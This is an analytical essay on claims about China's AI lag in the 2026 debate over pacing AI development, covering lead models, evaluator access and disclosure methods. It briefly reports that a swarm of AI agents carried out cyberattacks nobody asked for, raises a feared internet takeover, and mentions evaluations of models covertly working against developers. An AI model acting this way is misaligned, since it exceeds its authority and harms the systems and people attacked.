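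Stamos's forecast has an important ambiguity. A model six to seven months behind in late October was about level with the closed models of late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that hadn't yet reached users, which show roughly where the flaws were. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Mythos Preview had done, but it would be useful to a criminal.

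The December rankings show Chinese models far behind Fable 5.2, but Tang's forecast was about Fable 5, a model from June. A Chinese lab could match Fable 5 by the end of the year and still be 18 points behind the leader. In July, Kimi K3 fell short of Fable 5, scoring about 155.5 on Epoch's index against 160. To settle whether Tang was right, someone would have to give Fable 5 and the newest Chinese models the same broad set of tests.

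Outsiders can check labs' claims about an existing lead in the same way. Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, OpenAI told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek then released R1, which roughly matched o1, four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and six weeks after it released the full version. OpenAI's estimate was therefore accurate if the lead is measured from the preview, but too high if it is measured from the full release.

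Clark's statement to Congress fits the outside measurements less well. He wrote that R1 had cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Six months is close to Epoch's finding, but 18 is longer than any gap in Epoch's data for 2023 to 2025. He may have been using a stricter measure, but he didn't specify one. Overestimating the old lead makes DeepSeek's advance look more sudden than it was, which helped the case for tighter export controls.

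Outsiders' forecasts should also be checked against measurements. In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to the Artificial Analysis index and found that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 if the trends continued. Scaling01 distrusted that index and preferred Epoch's, on which the lines never crossed. Two months before the forecast date, Moonshot was not the leading Chinese lab on the Artificial Analysis index.

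## Claims about China in the 2026 debate over slowing down

In most cases so far, a lab cited a close rival as a reason to hurry. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several American labs began to say that AI should advance more slowly, which gave claims about China another use. If the United States can slow down only while it stays ahead, the size of its lead limits how much it can slow down. That gives people who want a slowdown a reason to call the lead large, and people who oppose one a reason to call it small.

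### Amodei's September essay

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down. By September he had changed his mind. That summer, staff at frontier labs had signed a public letter about preparing to "pace the frontier", which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, posting that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Mok (2026) reproduces his posts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

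Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

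Neither reason concerned China. Amodei had come to think that continuing at full speed was more dangerous, but he had not reported learning anything new about what autocracies would do if democracies slowed down.

He proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

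In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to protect that lead by not selling China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

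These requests fit together, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. But Anthropic had described the race in quite different ways while arguing to keep chips from China. In early 2025 it argued for tighter controls because DeepSeek had narrowed the gap. In May 2026 it wrote that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power and mainly had to avoid squandering it. The policy may be right in all these situations, but outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's support for it about which situation the company thinks it is in.

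Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He predicted that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thought that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei supports this with one example and by noting that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agrees. The remark about American companies is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which Amodei wrote partly because OpenAI had failed to prevent such a risk. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

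He believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But by Epoch's measure, that lead averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025. A delay of a year or two would erase a lead of that size unless something also slowed China down.

### Whether the danger is real, and who should set the pace

Altman and Musk both backed the essay on the day it appeared. Their support matters because American labs can't coordinate without them, but a favourable post doesn't commit anyone to a slower schedule. A company that is behind may also benefit when the leader slows down.

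According to Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, President Trump answered that whoever wins AI, wins. That claim is about the stakes rather than the size of the US lead, so someone who believes it may want to hurry even if China is very unlikely to catch up. The administration did take a small step towards coordination by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month.

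Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in test scores, cyber defence, robots or the number of factories using AI without leading in all of them. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard would worry if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or counter, because that would be a specific and usable advantage. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act against Taiwan, and tempt it to do so.

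This criticism applies more strongly to Amodei's military claim than to his safety claim. If a careless developer lost control of a powerful system, the system could do great harm even if the developer's country didn't lead in robots or factories, but that would also be true of a careless American developer.

Leavy argues that the plan would help China because a slowdown threatens both ways the United States could win: supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and reaching superintelligence first. He says China is already ahead in open-weight models, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but they became popular while American labs were going at full speed, so it isn't evidence about the effect of a slowdown. Leavy's point about superintelligence depends on how fast China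 would advance if American labs slowed, and the downloads don't show that either.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei as the messenger because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares, so a general slowdown might help keep it in first place. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly noted in China's Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both points are good reasons to discount Amodei's word on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, but weaker reasons to reject pacing, which people with no lab to protect also support. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks American labs feel trapped in a race mainly with one another and "to a lesser extent" with China, and he would leave the China question until the American labs can coordinate. American labs have often overtaken one another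 within weeks, so a lab that slowed down alone would probably lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one.

### How China heard it

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony", although Amodei doesn't speak for the American government. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China while restricting its chips and widening the American lead. That is a fair description of the plan. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

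Some people in China reason about Anthropic much as American labs reason about China. In a blog post published on 13 September and translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match his own specialist programming within six months or a year. He kept working on AI because he thought other companies' models would advance anyway if he held up DeepSeek's training, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's post doesn't establish DeepSeek's policy, but it shows that Anthropic's lead can give someone at a rival lab a reason to keep going.

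*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The writer concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

People also disagree about whether a large American lead would make a deal easier. The blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual deal. Both could be right, since a lead may give Washington more to bargain with, but China has little reason to sign if American negotiators insist on keeping that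 lead permanently.

### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, even those a lab used only internally, which answers Karpf. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself and delay one large training run by six weeks while other research continued.

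Amodei again rejected a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who fear that China would catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed three bills on chips. Here a lab was claiming that its rivals were far enough behind to permit caution, which needs checking as much as the usual claim that they are close.

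The answer depends on how large the precautions are. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does quantify some of Amodei's proposals, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

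| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to the training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei both accept that the United States is ahead. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take.

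### Why today's gap is the wrong number

On 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that everyone was using the wrong figure, because a country deciding whether to slow down needs to know how the gap would change once it did. They divided China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, based on its own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models to help with research. They singled out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and American labs can do something about it.

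An American slowdown would shrink the country's lead more slowly if China's progress depends partly on the American pace. In a simple model, the lead is seven months and both countries advance at the same speed until American labs halve theirs. If China continues as before, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 14 months. If half of China's progress depends on the American pace, that half also slows by half, so China advances at three quarters of its old speed. It then gains a quarter of a month each month and catches up after 28 months.

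In general, let *L* be the lead in months, *r* the fraction of their old speed at which American labs continue, and *s* the share of Chinese progress that depends on the American pace. China's speed is (1 − *s*) + *sr*, so the gap closes by (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) months each month, and the lead lasts *L* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)) months. By then, American labs are *L* / (1 − *s*) months behind their old schedule, which is the extra time they have gained for safety work. This total does not depend on *r*, so a milder slowdown takes longer to use up the lead but gains the same amount of time.

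| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the American pace | How long a seven-month lead lasts at half speed | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 19 months | 9 months |
| Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 56 months | 28 months |

Amodei's September rule, that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, is too strict if any of China's progress depends on the American pace. With a seven-month lead, democracies could slow by a year without falling behind if at least 42% of China's progress depended on that pace, and by two years if at least 71% did. With a four-month lead, the required shares rise to 67% and 83%.

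By Lifland's estimates, the 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of two to five months. A seven-month lead would cover that even if China didn't slow at all, but a four-month lead might not. The dependent share matters much more for a slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei hoped for in September. For the many years Lifland wants, the share would have to be very high, or the United States would need a deal.

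The share of China's progress that depends on the American pace can also decide who builds something dangerous first. Suppose that at full speed American labs are nine months from a dangerous ability and Chinese labs are 16 months away. If the Americans slow to half speed, they need 18 months, and China gets there two months before them if its own pace doesn't change. But if half of China's progress depends on the American pace, China needs about 21 months and the Americans still get there first.

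### What the model leaves out

Some of what China gets from the United States doesn't depend on how fast American labs move. Smuggled chips keep working when those labs slow down, so the share in the formula is smaller than the total American contribution to Chinese progress. Stopping the smuggling would slow China even if American labs didn't slow down.

The effect of an American slowdown on distillation would change over time. Chinese labs could keep copying existing American models for months after the slowdown began, but they would have less left to copy as they drew level, so overtaking would be harder than catching up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which works only while someone else is ahead.

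Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that the US lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model or copy its secrets overnight. He would use some of the time gained by pacing to improve the labs' security.

Parrack still thinks the United States can risk slowing down, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. He estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. If China caught up, American labs could speed up and pull ahead again. So far, the advantage in chips hasn't produced an ever-growing lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and explains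 how labs with few chips can compete by using them more efficiently. Parrack's estimate could still be right, because a lab that has caught up no longer benefits from following a leader, but nobody has yet observed the two countries level in the most advanced AI.

### Who knows the numbers

The public has a reasonable estimate of the lead but almost no estimate of the dependent share. According to *America First*, an article on Substack, Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something from US models", but there is no obvious way to measure how much. The article cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech but notes that Leech's confidence in it is unclear. It adds that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, so some American progress depends on China. American agencies have called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, while Toner thought it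 unlikely to be the main reason they kept up, and these views imply very different values of *s*.

| What the model needs | What is public | What is private, and who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the lead | Test scores of released models | How good internal models are. Each lab knows only its own |
| How much American labs slow down | Release dates and announced delays | The speed of research inside each lab. The lab knows, and so may its evaluators |
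| How much China depends on American models | Published methods, open-weight models, and American labs' counts of suspicious requests | The full logs, which American labs hold, and what each Chinese lab trained on, which that lab knows |
| How much China depends on American chips | Estimates from sales, satellite pictures and company statements | Smuggled and rented chips. Buyers and sellers know, and perhaps intelligence services |
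| How Beijing would respond | Official statements and plans | What China's leaders intend, if they have decided |

No lab has all of this evidence. The American government is probably best placed to combine it, since it can ask all American labs for their logs and has its own intelligence about chips.

A slowdown could also make the public figures misleading. Anthropic's pause in late November covered the general release of new models, not their development. If American labs stopped releasing models but kept improving them internally, the measured gap would shrink even if the real one grew. Outsiders would report that China was catching up, and a lab that wanted to end the pause could cite those reports. But holding back releases might slow distillation, because Chinese labs can't send requests to a model that customers can't use.

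If American labs waited 90 days between models, outsiders could watch whether Chinese progress slowed some months later, but such a short trial would probably reveal little about how much China depends on the American pace. Epoch's gap ranged from four to 14 months in three years with no slowdown, so a change of a month or two would be hard to notice. Several things are also changing at once. Late in 2026 Chinese models fell further behind on one leading index, and Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. If the crackdown was the main cause of that fall, *s* may be high, but if the main cause was limited access to chips, the fall is weak evidence of what China would do if American labs slowed down.

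## What labs could disclose so that claims can be checked

Much of the evidence missing from the debate over slowing down already exists in labs' logs, test results and internal memos. A lab that won't publish it in full can still let someone check a claim about a rival. The methods differ in who sees the evidence and how much everyone else must trust without checking.

### Publishing evidence without its source

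A lab can publish what it knows and remove whatever would identify the source. Anthropic's distillation reports did this by giving counts of accounts and exchanges from server logs. A lab with a human source could say whether that person saw the rival's training run or only heard about it, how long ago, and whether anyone else confirmed it. American intelligence agencies expect their analysts to describe the quality of their sources this way and to use probability words consistently, so that "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. If the story of a Chinese AGI project came second-hand from an investor, Altman could have told officials so in 2017 without naming anyone.

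If a lab disclosed what kind of evidence it had, that would help outsiders judge how often such evidence turns out to be wrong. They still couldn't check that the evidence was real, and the lab could leave out a source who disagreed. In a small field, even a vague description can expose someone. If only five people knew that a training run had failed, citing "a person with direct knowledge" would narrow the search to those five.

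Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. One reason is that if an investigator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigator was rigorous or just friendly to the lab. Cotra, who works at METR, is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but this reason applies equally to claims about rivals' progress.

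### Showing it to a reviewer who reports a verdict

When a lab has good reasons not to publish its evidence, it can show it to a government body or to a reviewer bound to secrecy. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report is one example. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A reviewer could likewise point out when a lab publicly claims that a rival is close but leaves out a condition from its internal assessment, such as whether the rival can get the chips.

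A verdict can also come with little evidence that readers can check. In a separate assessment, most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" because Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

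For an earlier review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed employees. A reviewer of a claim about a rival would usually have less to work with, because the lab itself would have only fragments of evidence. Existing documents would be the most valuable source, since the lab didn't write them with a reviewer in mind. Instead of only calling the claim "supported", the reviewer could more usefully report whether the evidence existed before the lab made its decision, whether any of it was first-hand, and whether it supported the lab's exact words.

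The value of a reviewer's verdict also depends on how often the reviewer approves weak claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of labs' claims about rivals rest on solid evidence, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the solid claims and 30% of the weak ones. Approval raises the chance that a claim is solid from 50% to 75%. If the reviewer needs the lab's goodwill and approves 60% of the weak claims instead, approval raises the chance only to 60%.

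A government reviewer depends less on the lab and may be able to compare the lab's evidence with secret intelligence or with other labs' logs. But governments can want a particular answer, as the Air Force did during the missile gap debate. Outsiders caught errors in the American agencies' advisory on distillation only because the agencies had published the details.

### A dated forecast with a stated test

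For claims about the future, a lab can make a forecast that others can score without seeing its evidence. For example, it might say there is a 70% chance that, by 30 June 2027, a Chinese developer will release a model scoring at least 160 on Epoch's index. It would also have to say whether a score within the margin of error counts and name the version of the index, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in.

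A single forecast about a rival is weak evidence of a lab's judgment, because even well-judged 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. A series is better evidence because bad luck becomes a less likely explanation for a poor record. If a lab made 20 independent forecasts at 70% and only ten came true, it was either overconfident or unlucky, and a well-calibrated lab would do that badly only about 5% of the time. Few labs have made close to 20 forecasts about rivals that are precise enough to score.

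Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a lab warns that a Chinese company will catch up by June, and the US government responds by tightening chip controls, the company may miss that date because of the warning. A forecast about a rival's internal model can't be scored until the rival releases the model or lets someone test it.

### Sealed forecasts

A lab that doesn't want rivals to read its forecast can seal it now and open it later. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file:

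1. The lab writes down the forecast, the test, the deadline and a probability, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters.
3. It publishes those 64 characters somewhere that reliably records the date.
4. On the opening date it publishes the file, and anyone can run the formula and check that the result matches.

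A lab could commit to a forecast about a rival without revealing it by adding random characters to the forecast file and publishing the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents. When the lab later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one, so the lab can't rewrite its forecast undetected. The random characters stop rivals from guessing the forecast by hashing thousands of sentences like "Moonshot will match us by March 2027" until one matches.

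In early 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's strongest AI company for over a year. Anthropic could have proved this if it had sealed a memo to that effect in 2023 by publishing its hash, then later released the memo. A lab can seal evidence such as server logs in the same way. That would prove the logs hadn't changed since the sealing date, but not that they were genuine to begin with.

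The main weakness is that a lab can seal many forecasts and open only the ones that came true. Suppose it seals ten independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so a single correct forecast would be almost no evidence of skill. A lab could also seal 12 forecasts of the same event, each naming a different month of the year, and open the one that turns out to be right.

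A lab that seals its forecasts could later reveal only the correct ones. To prevent this, it could put all its forecasts in one file, announce the opening date when it seals them, and agree that anything it fails to open counts as wrong. It should also say in advance where it will publish the file's hash, or it could secretly seal a second set elsewhere. Even then, a sealed forecast is no use to an official who has to decide this month, and mainly helps people judge how far to trust the lab next time.

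### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 two labs began letting outsiders work on their premises as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did so because it wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as details of its computing and training. The company hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

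Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to alignment colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

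These terms look better than those for the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. How much better these terms are will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat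 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Redactions in set categories, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
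| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |
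| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's and use Goodfire's own tools | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Two of OpenAI's terms would matter a great deal if an evaluator investigated a claim about a rival. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of what a lab knows about competitors is probably in employees' heads. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo describe its working conditions an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could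 learn things about OpenAI's internal models that the public can't.

None of the five assignments is about competitors. The evaluators see the host's models, not its competitors', so they can't confirm that a competitor is close. But they could find out what the host believes about its competitors and why. METR is best placed to do this at Anthropic because it is examining safety practices there. One of those practices depends on whether Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. METR could ask to see that evidence, or the memo in which managers concluded that they had none. It could then report whether their judgement was reasonable, even if it had to keep the details confidential.

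Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Amodei now wants legislation on embedded evaluators, which could fix that weakness if the law let someone other than the lab choose them. For now, METR's main power is to leave and say why, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has so heavily publicised its decision to invite METR in.

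### One evaluator in two labs

METR, a non-profit that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, might seem able to settle which of them is ahead. It had even wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about their pace of progress. For a month, it had much of what it would need to check the four companies' claims about one another.

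METR didn't publish a ranking, and says it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Each company could approve or withhold its own non-public information, and could drop out without the public knowing. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A company that feared coming last in a public ranking would probably not have taken part.

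METR's confidentiality rules restrict access to companies' secrets even within the organisation. Under the rules METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to it by a codename. Staff must not use non-public information to comment on labs. For example, they must not say that a lab "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability", which is the kind of statement that would let outsiders check a claim about a rival. The policy makes an exception for official communication, so METR could publish a comparison if its agreements with both labs allowed it.

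Both labs would have to accept that even a vague result reveals something about their progress. If a lab with an internal model at 170 points learns that its rival is within three points, it knows the rival is between 167 and 173. A coarser answer, such as "neither is more than six months ahead", would reveal less but would still refute a claim that the other lab had pulled far ahead.

Cryptography can limit what the evaluator and the labs learn. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. Two labs could compare test scores in the same way. But the method doesn't verify the scores the labs enter, so they would still need an evaluator to run the same test on both models and certify the results.

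Comparisons of this kind would cover only the labs that take part. No Chinese lab is known to have given METR access, and claims about Chinese labs have influenced American policy the most. To check a claimed gap between an American lab and its Chinese rivals, an evaluator inside the American lab could measure its internal model but would have to estimate the Chinese labs' capabilities from their released models.

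### What the law already requires

A lab that sells shares to the public takes a legal risk when it describes its competitors. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that rivals under looser rules could move faster. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy the shares can sue if the final version of such a filing contains an important false statement or omits a fact readers need to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. American law's special protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares to the public.

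The word "could" still makes Anthropic's warnings hard to prove false. But American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a known problem as a mere possibility. If Anthropic knew that a rival had already overtaken it, warning that rivals might do so could mislead investors and expose it to a lawsuit. The filing is therefore some evidence that Anthropic didn't know of such a rival, but little evidence of how close it thinks the nearest one is.

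Opinions have more protection. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about this part of the Securities Act, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the company lacked the basis a reasonable investor would expect. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a lab that told investors "we believe no competitor is within six months of us" would need to have looked into its competitors' progress.

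Investors can sue only if they lose money, so securities law mostly discourages companies from making themselves look too good. A lab that exaggerates how close its rivals are makes its own shares look less attractive, so its investors will seldom have grounds to sue. Securities law is therefore a better check on claims that rivals are far behind than on the alarming claims labs make to governments.

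California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids a frontier AI developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from "its frontier models" or about how it manages catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

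These rules don't cover a claim such as "Moonshot is two months behind us" on its own, because it concerns neither the speaker's own models nor its safety measures. They might cover a claim about a rival if a lab uses it to justify changing its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had "rigorously confirmed" a rival's release of a dangerous model without comparable protections, and had lowered its own requirements as its framework allows. If it had confirmed nothing, it would have made a false statement about following its framework. Anthropic is less exposed because its framework doesn't require it to announce whether it thinks it is in the lead, so it can avoid making a false statement by saying nothing.

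SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, for example to protect trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. When a lab redacts a passage about its rivals, the original should still exist if someone with legal authority asks for it within that time.

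### The case against disclosure

Disclosure can do harm even when the lab is telling the truth. It can help rivals evade detection, and a source who is exposed will stop talking. Disclosure can also create legal risk for the lab. If a new recruit described a former employer's unreleased model, the lab may be holding that company's trade secrets, and showing them to a reviewer could help the company sue. The lab might prefer to withhold the evidence, even if people then don't believe its claim.

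Competition law is another obstacle. Cotra says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, so labs learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. Public statements carry legal risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war. A lab that announced "we will hold back our next model for as long as our rival does" might face a similar accusation, even if its motive was safety. Forecasting the rival's test scores without making an offer is much less risky, as is giving evidence only to a government reviewer.

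One objection to disclosure is that accurate information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows this in a mathematical model of several teams trying to build advanced AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner then avoids disaster with probability *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

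With two teams, the safety level that each chooses in equilibrium, never above 1, depends on what it knows:

- If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses *μ*/(2*e*).
- If each team knows only its own skill *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*).
- If both skills are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

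These formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in all three columns, which fits the paper's conclusion that information increases the danger. But real labs already know a lot about their own progress, so disclosure would move them from the second row to the third. That move doesn't change the risk in the first column, lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile, and raises it in the third, where skill matters more. When skills are public, a team with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead, but two teams that learn they are level take almost no care.

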